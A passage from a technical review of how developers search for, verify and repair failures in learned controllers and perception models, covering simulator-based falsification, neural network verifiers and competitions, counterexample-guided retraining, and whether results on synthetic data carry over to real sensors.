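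Performance also fluctuated on clear afternoons, although the runway was easy to see. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the camera's view at those times. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the counterexamples with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, and every run succeeded, so the failures came from the network rather than the controller.

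They then trained new networks on the same number of images as the original. They also took the network trained on random images and continued its training with 20 percent more images of various kinds.

| Training data | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original images | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random images from the scene program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton images from the scene program | 83% | 0.6% |
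| Images emphasizing the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random images, plus 20% more random images | 85% | Not reported |
| Random images, plus 20% from a learned distribution of failures | 82% | Not reported |
| Random images, plus 20% from the intersection | 73% | Not reported |

Most of the improvement came from covering the conditions broadly, without reference to failures. This also fixed the problems with time of day and clouds. The last three rows provide the comparison that the 2018 study lacked. In them, adding failure images gave worse results than adding the same number of ordinary images. Adding intersection images reduced the success rate by nine points. The network that did best overall was also trained on many intersection images, but in a newly generated training set, and it performed worse than the random and Halton networks on the rest of the runway.

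Dreossi and colleagues tested mostly on failures, while Fremont and colleagues tested over the full range of conditions, where gains in some conditions can be outweighed by losses in others. Results also depend on the proportion of added scenes and, as in the Scenic experiments, on their breadth. Even the best taxiing network failed 14 percent of the time, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system.

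### When a search finds nothing

How much evidence a failed search provides depends on the search method. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model as the optimizer. It read the requirement, the names of the inputs and the results of recent tests, then proposed the next test. Compared with tools from a 2025 competition, it ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements. The table shows five of the 21 requirements, with the number of successful searches out of ten and, in parentheses, the average number of simulations in those successful searches.

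| Requirement | Language model | Best competing tool | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 120 for 20 seconds (AT1) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
| Gear changes (AT51) | 0 | 10 (8.7) | 1 (923) |
| Chasing cars (CCx) | 10 (9.0) | 10 (110.5) | 7 (338.1) |
| Neural network controller (NN) | 1 (97.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| Steam condenser (SC) | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

The language model had at most 100 simulations per search and the others up to 1,500, so its failures might be partly due to the lower limit. It did best when the names of the inputs revealed what they do. For the speed limit, it reasoned that full throttle and no braking would make the car go fastest, and it succeeded on its first attempt every time.

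Random sampling never broke the speed limit in ten searches of 1,500 simulations each. After 15,000 random tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.02 percent of such tests would fail. This bound applies only to the distribution from which the tests came, and people don't choose throttle positions at random. A driver who holds the accelerator down will break the limit every time. An optimizer doesn't provide even this bound, because it chooses each test based on the results of earlier ones.

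The range of conditions tested matters as much as the method. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) examines a driving controller that appears highly reliable under its training conditions, typically one road surface and one starting state. Only 16.9 percent of 1,152 simulated trials under varied conditions were acceptable. Deriving situations from the requirement itself is one way to avoid overlooking them. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) constructs every distinct starting scene that a temporal-logic specification describes, along with a diverse set of continuations. It covers the starting scenes systematically, although each scene still stands for many possible runs.

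### Steering new data toward failures

Recent work adjusts the training data after each round of testing. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied driving models that turn camera images and instructions into a planned path. They inserted a pedestrian stepping out from behind a vehicle into 3D reconstructions of real streets. They sorted the scenarios into four levels of difficulty by time to collision, and generated new data in proportion to the model's failure rate m at each level b:

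> share of new scenarios at level b = m(b) / (sum of m over all levels)

For example, if the failure rates at the four levels were 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent, a batch of 400 scenarios would contain 160, 120, 80 and 40 from those levels. Each level also has a small minimum, so that none disappears from the batch.

Over five rounds, the share of test scenarios without a predicted collision rose from 26.1 to 57.9 percent for the model AutoVLA and from 39.0 to 76.5 percent for ReCogDrive. As in the taxiing study, much of the gain did not depend on steering. With the same amount of training, ReCogDrive reached 75.1 percent with steered data and 69.1 percent with an even mix, so the even mix produced about five sixths of the improvement seen with steered data.

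Luo and colleagues also show that a model can improve its score without driving better. They normally paired each scenario with an identical one without the pedestrian. When they left these pairs out of training, ReCogDrive's collision-free share rose to 94.4 percent, but its progress on the empty road fell from 67 to 22 percent of the reference. It had learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian was there. A safety requirement therefore needs to be paired with one that penalizes a car for not making progress.

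Retraining that improves a model's isolated decisions can make its driving worse. In the first tests, each model produced a plan at fixed points along a path driven by a rule-based expert. When AutoVLA controlled the simulated car itself, its collision rate was 35.6 percent before this retraining and 74.9 percent after it. Two more rounds of training, in which AutoVLA's own decisions moved the car, reduced the rate to 12.3 percent.

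Results are more favorable in robotics, where *F4R* (2026) reconstructs a robot's real failures in simulation and concentrates training on variations of them. The robot then succeeded in 90.0 percent of trials on the kind of case it had failed on before, compared with 77.5 percent for a method that combined simulated and real training without this focus. It succeeded in 93.75 percent of trials on the original tasks, so there is no sign that the focus on failures harmed performance there.

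### Failures that exist only in the simulator

An optimizer searches for low scores, whatever their cause. If a simulator calculates braking incorrectly in one region of the search space, the optimizer may repeatedly return counterexamples from that region, and retraining on them would then fit the model to a flaw in the software.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, measured how often simulators disagree by running the same scenarios in a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. The two gave the same pass-or-fail result on 78.5 percent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 percent for another. Most of these matching results were passes. The paper reports that only 6.5 and 9.3 percent of the simple simulator's failures recurred in the detailed one. These two figures are doubtful because they don't fit the other rates in the paper, but the search results also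 suggest that few of the simple simulator's failures recur. In a scenario where another car cuts in, six searches with the simple simulator ran about 3,700 tests and found no failures that the detailed one confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures each.

They address this by training a classifier to predict whether the simulators will agree. The search uses the fast simulator when agreement is likely and the detailed one otherwise. On average, this found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using only the detailed simulator for the same amount of time. The search still missed some failures. When the researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20 percent failed in one scenario and 16 percent in another.

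Tools that search a learned approximation of the system have the same problem, because a counterexample found in the approximation may not occur in the original system. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) train a neural network or a decision tree to imitate the system, because searching the imitation is faster. With the neural network, they rerun each counterexample on the original system. If it doesn't recur, they add a constraint that excludes it and search again.

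Rerunning a counterexample catches errors in the approximation but not errors in the simulator used for the check, some of which are easy to overlook. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane, their flight simulator, seemed to draw no rain when the rain setting was below about 25 percent, so they excluded those values. Otherwise, some tests recorded as light rain would actually have used images of dry weather.

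## Counterexamples found by neural network verifiers

When a simulator search finds no failure in a neural network, a verifier can determine whether one exists. Verifiers return counterexamples as lists of input values, such as distances and angles or pixels, rather than as descriptions of scenes. Developers can use these counterexamples as training data.

### How a verifier covers every input

Most current verifiers alternate between two steps. They calculate bounds on the network's outputs, and where the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into smaller parts. A network with one input is enough to show both steps:

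> y = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1

ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the specification is y ≤ 0.4.

The simplest bounds treat each term separately. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but includes values on both sides of 0.4, so the result is inconclusive. The bounds are loose because they allow x to be 1 in the first term and 0.5 in the second.

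Better bounds keep track of x. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz, which gives:

> y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + α

This bound reaches 1 with α = 0, but with α = 0.5 it is 0.5 for every x, which would prove a limit of 0.6 without splitting. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026), automatically adjusts slopes like α to tighten its bounds.

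A bound of 0.5 still doesn't settle whether y ≤ 0.4, so the verifier splits the range at x = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. Below that point y = x, and above it y = 1 − x, so each half is a linear problem. The first half violates the specification when x is above 0.4, and the second when x is below 0.6, so every x strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 is a counterexample.

Larger networks need many splits. A verifier can split the range of an input or split a ReLU unit into its "on" and "off" cases. Splitting inputs works well for the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, but an image has thousands. The 300 ReLU units in each ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of "on" and "off", and verification is practical only because good bounds rule out most of them in large groups. Verification is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every network.

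Verifiers usually stop at the first counterexample. The whole set of counterexamples is more useful for generating training data, because a developer can draw as many inputs from it as needed. The tool NNV can compute this set exactly for some networks.

### Verifying, retraining and verifying again

Developers can use a verifier in a loop:

1. Run the verifier on the network and its specification.
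2. If the specification holds, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the training data with an acceptable output, and retrain.
4. Go back to the first step, because retraining may have moved the failure elsewhere.

In the small network, retraining can move a failure to a different input. Suppose retraining can change only the point b at which the second ReLU switches on, and changes it as little as possible. The worst counterexample is x = 0.5, where y = 0.5. Moving b from 0.5 to 0.45 lowers y to 0.4 at that input, but y now peaks at 0.45 when x = 0.45. The next round moves b to 0.425, and y then peaks at 0.425. Each round halves the excess over the limit of 0.4 but never removes it, so the loop never ends. If the developer adds a safety margin by retraining for y ≤ 0.39 but verifying y ≤ 0.4, the loop ends after four rounds of retraining.

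Repair methods differ mainly in how they remove a counterexample. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) describes some that add it to the training set, some that add a constraint to training, and some that use a verifier to compute new weights.

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, add a constraint. They convert the specification into a score that is negative when the network violates it, much like the temporal-logic scores for simulated runs. One ACAS Xu rule says that when the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not have the worst score. The networks give worse advisories higher scores, so the rule becomes:

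> s = (highest score among the other four advisories) − (score of "clear of conflict")

An optimizer searches for inputs that make s as low as possible. The tool then retrains the network with a penalty for each counterexample i:

> new loss = original loss + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −sᵢ)

Each weight μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles whenever its counterexample remains after a round of training. A verifier checks the whole input set only when the optimizer finds no more counterexamples, so this slow step usually runs just once.

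Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested SpecRepair on 36 repair problems for ACAS Xu networks, with a three-hour limit for each. They had no access to the original training data, so they sampled inputs uniformly and used the original network's outputs as labels. They compared SpecRepair with three other methods. nRepair sends inputs that break the rule to a modified copy of the network. DL2 adds logical constraints to the loss but does not verify the result. Minimal modification uses a verifier to find a small change to the weights.

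| Method | Problems repaired | Same advisory as original network (median) | Average change in scores (median) | Time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 6.0 | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | – | Time limit reached |

nRepair fixed one more network and was far faster, but it changed about one advisory in eight. SpecRepair preserved the networks' behavior much better. One repaired network is an exception, with a listed agreement of 14.5 percent although its scores changed by only 0.15 on average. This may be a misprint, but small changes can also swap advisories whose scores are nearly equal.

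All the successful repairs concerned the rule about distant, slow intruders. No method solved the other three problems, which involved two different rules and a combination of five. Katz and colleagues had already judged it acceptable to violate what appears to be the same rule, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can enforce a rule than that it made the networks safer. The 99.5 percent agreement is with the faulty network, not the lookup table, so it does not measure correctness.

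Repairing several counterexamples at once can reduce a network's accuracy more than repairing one. On a network that recognizes handwritten digits with 97.8 percent accuracy, repairing one counterexample lowered accuracy to a median of 96.0 percent, and repairing ten at once lowered it to 93.1 percent.

### When the loop ends

Boetius and colleagues proved that if the loop ends, the result is at least a local optimum, meaning that no nearby setting of the weights satisfies the specification with a smaller loss. Whether the loop ends depends on the model, the inputs and the counterexamples.

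| Model | Inputs | Counterexample used | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded region with flat sides | Worst one | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Worst one | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst one | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst one | No |
| Any model | Any | Any one | No |

For a linear model, the worst counterexample is always at a corner of the input region. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so the loop needs at most 32 rounds of retraining. In a neural network, the worst counterexample can be anywhere in the region and can move after retraining, as it did in the small network above. Retraining could change only one weight in that network, so the example doesn't answer the open question, which is about retraining all the weights.

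A very simple model is enough to illustrate the last row of the table. Suppose the model outputs θ − x, which must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1, and training chooses the smallest θ that meets this specification at the counterexamples found so far. A verifier that always returns the worst counterexample returns x = 1, so training sets θ to 1 and the loop ends. But a verifier that returns any counterexample could return 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, and so on toward 1/2. θ would then take these same values and never reach 1/2, so the specification would continue to fail.

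Arbitrary counterexamples work well in practice. Boetius and colleagues compared a verifier that stops at the first counterexample with one that finds the worst. Finding the worst often took fewer rounds, but on the ACAS Xu and digit networks, stopping at the first was usually faster overall because each round was shorter. They also tried a quick attack, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most worsens the score. On the digit network, it was about ten times faster than the verifier that stops early, and it sometimes found worse violations. It therefore makes sense to use quick attacks to find most of the counterexamples and save the verifier for the end, when attacks find nothing more and a proof is needed to show that the specification holds.

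Sometimes no amount of retraining can repair a model. For linear models that look up positions in a database, Boetius and colleagues replaced the loop with a direct calculation that finds a repair whenever one exists. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72 percent of the models met the specification, so the other 28 percent could not be repaired. The SpecRepair loop achieved 58 percent, so it also failed on some models that could be repaired. A developer whose loop doesn't end may need a larger model or a different specification rather than more counterexamples.

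### Which output to train on

A specification usually describes a set of acceptable outputs, not the correct one. At x = 0.5, the small network's specification allows 0.4, 0.1 and −3 equally. To turn this counterexample into a training example, the developer can penalize outputs that violate the specification, use the nearest acceptable output as the label, or get the label from an oracle, a trusted source of correct answers.

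A penalty doesn't need a label. It falls to zero once y is at most 0.4, and the other training data determine the exact value of y. But in a gap there may be no other data nearby, so the network's output may satisfy the rule and still be wrong. The other data can also conflict with the penalty. In the ACAS Xu repairs, the labels came from the faulty network, so some may have broken the rule.

Projection uses the nearest acceptable output as the label, in this case 0.4. This works with any ordinary training program, but the label lies exactly on the limit, so even a slightly high prediction breaks the rule again. Training on this label also penalizes an output of 0.1, which might be correct.

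With several outputs, projection can choose the wrong action. For example, an ACAS Xu rule requires that "clear of conflict" not have the best score when an intruder is dead ahead and closing. Suppose the network gives it 1.0, "weak left" 1.2 and "strong right" 1.5, where lower is better. The smallest correction moves the first two scores to 1.1 each. "Weak left" then ties for best only because it had the second-best score, even if the aircraft should turn strongly right. A penalty based on the gap between the two best scores also pushes the network toward "weak left".

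An oracle, such as the ACAS Xu lookup table, avoids this problem. For a camera image, the oracle may have to be a person, which limits how many counterexamples a developer can use. An oracle can also expose a mistake in the specification. If the table's output violates the specification, the network can't both match the table and satisfy the specification, so the developer should check the table against the specification before retraining.

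Choosing a label for a counterexample is easier when the specification allows only one acceptable answer. In a local robustness test of an image classifier, for example, the altered image keeps the original's label, provided the change is too small to alter what the image shows.

More precise specifications also narrow the choice. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates them from labeled data, because handwritten specifications often leave much of the input space uncovered. It trains a decision tree that divides the inputs into boxes, and uses the labels in each box to set a range of acceptable outputs. Its specifications had an F1 score up to 53 percent higher than handwritten ones. F1 here combines how much of the data the specifications cover with how often the covered data obey them.

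The statistical guarantee for these specifications is weaker than it looks. If a specification is 97 percent accurate on 50,000 examples, its true accuracy should be at least 96.45 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But examples outside a specification's box count as correct, so a specification whose box contains only 100 of the 50,000 examples would still be 99.9 percent accurate if its range were wrong for half of them. The calculation also assumes that the specification was chosen independently of the data, but AutoSpec derives it from the same examples. Developers most need labels in gaps in the data, and the acceptable range is least reliable there because it can come only from examples elsewhere in the box.

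### How large a network verifiers can handle

In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems in the field's annual competition, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 sets. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

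The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven sets from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
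| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Small networks like ACAS Xu are now easy to verify. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, whereas some originally took days.

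For larger networks, size alone does not reliably predict how hard a problem is. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG16, but some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many weights as VGG16, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. Those problems allow every color value to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

Verifiers can sometimes find counterexamples where they can't find proofs. The Collins Aerospace network has nearly as many inputs as the SqueezeDet car detector, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for each of the Collins network's six problems. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks, but α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples. A developer who only wants training data doesn't need a proof, but can't show without one that retraining has removed every failure.

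Pixel bounds can't easily describe changes such as an aircraft moving sideways. The taxiing problems avoid this by placing an image generator in front of the controller. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centerline, its heading error, and two numbers that control other features of the scene. The verifier can cover every image that the generator produces from inputs within given ranges, but the proof doesn't apply to real images that the generator can't produce.

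Another set, cersyve, contains safety certificates, which are networks that indicate whether a controlled system can stay safe. For each control task, it includes one certificate from initial training and one after fine-tuning. Its developers' full software can use a verifier to guide training. α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve certificates and found counterexamples for the other six. These networks have at most six inputs and about 4,000 weights, so they are even smaller than the ACAS Xu networks.

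### Wrong "verified" answers

Verifiers can contain bugs. Running the network on a reported counterexample shows whether it is real, but a false proof is harder to detect because there may be no known counterexample to the property.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known failures that are hard to find. They trained each network to give a wrong answer at chosen points and correct answers around them. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, including an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks, and any verifier that claimed to prove a property violated by one of them had to be wrong.

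Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, which replaces each small patch of an image with its average. On two of these networks, each tool wrongly "verified" all ten properties in one of its two modes. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly "verified" 29 of 30 properties across two vision transformers and one network with another type of activation function. The fourth tool, PyRAT, gave no false proofs but didn't support the vision transformers. No tool gave a false proof on the simpler networks.

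Zhou and colleagues traced the average-pooling errors to a library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share. The library assumed that pooling patches never overlap, an error its developers have since fixed. Agreement between verifiers that share code is therefore weak evidence that their results are correct. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown.

Such errors still occur. On the 60 SoundnessBench problems in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN received one penalty for an incorrect answer and NeuralSAT received eight. Vibecheck received none and found 39 counterexamples. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the next best tool reported 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the problem set's creators had removed cases where attacks could find counterexamples, so the competition couldn't show whether ACT was right. In 2023, Marabou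 also reported proofs of every property in this set, and those results were unsound.

Verifiers don't have to be trusted if they produce a proof that a simpler program checks. So far this works mainly for small networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests a proof-producing version of Marabou on the only four competition problem sets it can reasonably handle: ACAS Xu, cersyve, a sentence classifier with about 4,000 weights, and part of a set of image classifiers. The competition's organizers hope to eventually require such proofs from every tool.

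Rounding errors can also invalidate a counterexample, because an input that barely breaks the specification in the verifier's arithmetic may satisfy it when other software runs the same network. The 2026 competition reran every counterexample in one fixed version of a standard program, and let a counterexample overrule another tool's proof only if it broke the specification with no tolerance for rounding. Before adding a counterexample to the training data, developers can similarly rerun it on the software and hardware that the deployed network will use.

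## Whether results on synthetic data hold in the real world

Rerunning a counterexample on the deployed hardware confirms what the network does with that input, but not that a real sensor would ever record it. Proofs have a similar limit. Suppose a verifier or an exhaustive test shows that a model f gives an acceptable output for every scene description s in a set S:

> for every s in S, f(render(s)) is acceptable

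Once deployed, the model receives camera(s, u) instead, where u is everything the description leaves out, such as dirt on the lens, worn paint or sensor noise. The guarantee still holds only if the model responds to the camera's image as it does to the rendered one. A proof about f and the renderer cannot establish this, because u appears in neither.

*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) lists differences between simulated and real laser scans of two intersections, in Hannover and Los Angeles. The task was to train detectors only on the simulated scans and then find objects in the real ones. The simulated intersections (digital twins) contained no walking pedestrians, so a detector could meet every requirement in the twin without being tested on one. The simulated scans had about 220,000 points, compared with 50,000 in the test scans. Simulated objects were smaller and sparser than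 real ones, their bounding boxes were tighter than those in the real annotations, and the Hannover twin was offset from the real sensor's position.

### Four kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a synthetic input matches the real input it stands for. It can mean how real the input looks, whether its statistics match, whether its label is right, or whether the model under test behaves the same on both inputs. An input can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

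In *Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images* (2026), two radiology fellows examined 130 real and 130 synthetic scans. They identified the synthetic scans better than chance, but lesion shapes had nearly the same distribution in both groups (Cramér's V = 0.076).

The opposite can also happen. Developers often measure statistical fidelity with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares features that a neural network extracts from real and synthetic images. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, warn that an image can look realistic or score well on such measures while containing an impossible anatomical structure. Their toolkit, developed at the FDA, therefore also reports a constraint violation rate:

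> violation rate = (synthetic images that break at least one rule) / (all synthetic images)

The rules can come from anatomy, such as limits on the shape of a skull, or from the range of values in real images. A range taken from real images will also flag real but rare anatomy, just as rules learned from patient records can exclude rare patients.

Labels can be wrong even when a program computes them. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) rendered the same landing approaches with Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. The runway corner coordinates in the public database they started from were typically several meters off, and the same coordinates could fall in different places in different tools. An error of a few meters at a corner makes the label unusable, so they measured the corners separately for each tool. In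 medical imaging, Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025) simulated the physics of breast imaging to get labels for every pixel, which are very hard to get for real scans.

For training, accurate labels matter more than realistic images. Crude images can help a network become accurate on real inputs, as Rüter and colleagues' pasted cut-outs of people did. *Evaluating Synthetic Data's Effectiveness* (2025), a white paper from the defense company Thales, notes that odd-looking samples sometimes help a network generalize. But a network trained on labels with a consistent error learns to repeat it. If a twin's boxes are 10 percent too small in each dimension, a detector that learns them perfectly will produce boxes with only 73 percent (0.9³) of the correct volume.

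A test on synthetic data should give the same result the developer would have obtained in reality, so the model's behavior on an image matters more than how realistic the image looks. Even a cartoonish image is good test evidence if the model fails on it exactly when it would fail on the real scene. If the model performs better on the synthetic image than on the real scene, the image is bad evidence, however realistic it looks. Labels still matter, because a wrong label can make a correct output count as a failure.

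Test fidelity therefore depends on both the data and the model. A simulator that is adequate for one network may not be adequate for another, or for the same network after retraining. Thales' *Why Defence AI needs synthetic data you can measure, not just generate* advises asking whether data are good enough for a particular use, set of conditions and class of model.

### Running one model on a real scene and its copy

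The most direct way to measure behavior is to run the same model on real scenes and on synthetic copies of them. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, using 96 frames from KITTI, a public set of recordings from a car. They trained ten diffusion models to produce copies in the style of Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of the KITTI recordings frame by frame with the same camera path. They then ran three networks on each photograph and its ten copies. One network predicts the steering, one marks the drivable area and one marks the lane lines.

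The table shows four of the ten generators. Similarity measures how closely each copy matches the Virtual KITTI frame it should reproduce. The other columns show how closely the network's output on the copy matches its output on the photograph. In every column, 1 is a perfect match.

| What the generator's training rewarded | Image similarity | Steering agreement | Drivable-area agreement | Lane-line agreement |
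|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the image only | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Also the same drivable area | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Also the same steering output | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Also the same evidence for steering | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

Agreement was poor throughout. The first generator's average steering score was about 0.37, which is the score for two predictions that differ by 0.2. On drivable area, the overlap between its two marked areas was only 38 percent of their combined area. Image fidelity was also a poor guide to agreement, since the two generators with the least faithful images had the best agreement on drivable area. Rewarding a generator for preserving the steering output reduced steering agreement from 0.36 to 0.25.

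A network can produce the same output for a photograph and its synthetic copy for different reasons. For example, it might predict the same steering angle from the lane markings in the photograph and from the sky in the copy. To detect this, Safaei and colleagues change each image as little as possible until the network's output moves by a set amount. The changed pixels form a map of what the network relied on, and the researchers compare the maps for the two images.

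In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (15 percent), the copy ranked well on image similarity and output agreement but badly on evidence. The rankings are relative to the study, so this count does not measure how often a mismatch would be harmful. On 60 pairs from other scenes, output agreement was almost uncorrelated with the distance between the maps (−0.07 to −0.02, depending on the network).

Noisy maps could also produce a correlation near zero. For two of the three networks, a second method of finding the evidence ranked the generators differently. However, in a control experiment, the maps revealed a deliberately planted dependence that output agreement missed. Training generators to match the evidence brought no significant improvement.

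The reason for a matching output makes little difference for the 96 scenes, but it matters when a developer uses the generator for scenes that have no photograph. A network that bases its output on the sky will give different outputs when the sky changes.

Low agreement can also have more than one cause. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tests detectors trained on real images on generated frames, and notes that its scores combine two errors. The reconstruction may put an object in slightly the wrong place, and the generator may make it look wrong. Developers have to distinguish the two because improving the generator will not correct an object's position.

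Aviation has less evidence of this kind. According to *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, public runway data sets usually contain few or no real images, and the study relied on a small private collection. Bougacha and colleagues compared simulators with one another but tested only on synthetic images, so they did not measure the gap between synthetic images and real landings.

### Learning the source instead of the task

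Another risk of mixing real and synthetic training data is that a model may learn to recognize which source an image came from. Suppose a developer has 28 real images that contain a target and 1,250 that don't, and adds 1,250 synthetic images that all contain one. A model that answers "target" for every synthetic image and "no target" for every real one will be right on 2,500 of the 2,528 images, or 98.9 percent, but will miss every real target. Researchers call this a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

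Thales studied a similar problem with images made from acoustic data. It had only 28 real images with the target object, along with about 1,250 real images without it and about 1,250 synthetic images of each kind. Thales made the synthetic images in the 3D program Blender, then used a generative network to give them the style of real ones. It also added rotated, mirrored and noisy copies of the real target images.

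The table shows results for four training sets. The F2 score weights recall more heavily than precision and depends on the threshold above which the model reports a target. PR AUC measures how well the model ranks targets above other images, regardless of the threshold. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| Training data | F2, real test | F2, synthetic test | PR AUC, real test | PR AUC, synthetic test |
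|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Real and synthetic | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Real and half as much synthetic | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Real only | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The model trained only on synthetic images looks useless on real ones by F2, but it has the best PR AUC of the four. The likely reason is a poor threshold, which must have been set on synthetic images because this model had no real ones for validation. It may have ranked real targets fairly well, in which case a few labeled real images could correct the threshold. These comparisons are uncertain because there were so few real targets. In some experiments, 11 of the 28 went into training, which left at most 17 for validation and testing together, so one missed target would change recall by about six percentage points or more.

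Thales examined how a network represents real and synthetic images by plotting its embeddings, the lists of numbers in the last layer before the decision. It used UMAP, which reduces each list to a point on a flat plot and places similar lists close together. For the model trained on both real and synthetic images, the training data formed four clusters: real targets, real non-targets, synthetic targets and synthetic non-targets. On new images, the synthetic targets and non-targets were still clearly separated, but the real targets and non-targets were mixed together.

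The training set for this model had nearly equal numbers of all four kinds, so the source did not predict the label, and the shortcut in the 98.9 percent example would not have helped. The network still separated the sources and in effect learned an easy task for synthetic images and a harder one for real images. Thales found that the synthetic images had less fine detail and noise, a difference that this type of network detects easily. Clusters by source suggest a shortcut but do not prove one, because a network can represent the source without using it in its decision. Here, the much lower scores on real images point to a genuine problem.

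Thales measures the quality of synthetic data by the difference between a model's scores on real and synthetic tests. This difference should be near zero, but a small difference shows only that a model performs about equally on both sources, and it may perform badly on both. For example, the model trained only on real data has the smallest difference in PR AUC, 0.03, but also the lowest score on real images.

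One remedy uses the fact that a program which edits an image can record the pixels it changed. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, penalize a classifier for relying on those pixels:

> new loss = classification loss + α · ‖sensitivity of the correct class's score to the edited pixels‖²

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which the background misleadingly predicts the type of bird. Editing the backgrounds with an image generator raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.2 to 71.4 percent, and adding the penalty raised it to 80.7 percent. On wildlife photographs from different locations, the penalty increased accuracy only from 83.5 to 84.4 percent.

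In a related experiment on locating birds, penalizing randomly chosen pixels gave worse results than no penalty, so the benefit comes from knowing where each pixel came from. The method suits real objects on edited backgrounds. In a fully rendered scene, the object is also synthetic, so penalizing background pixels can't stop a network from learning the object's unrealistic texture.

### Why one generator cannot supply both training and test data

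Suppose a simulator draws the edges of every runway slightly too sharply. A detector can learn to look for sharp edges and will then pass any test from the same simulator, however many images it uses, because the training and test images share the flaw.

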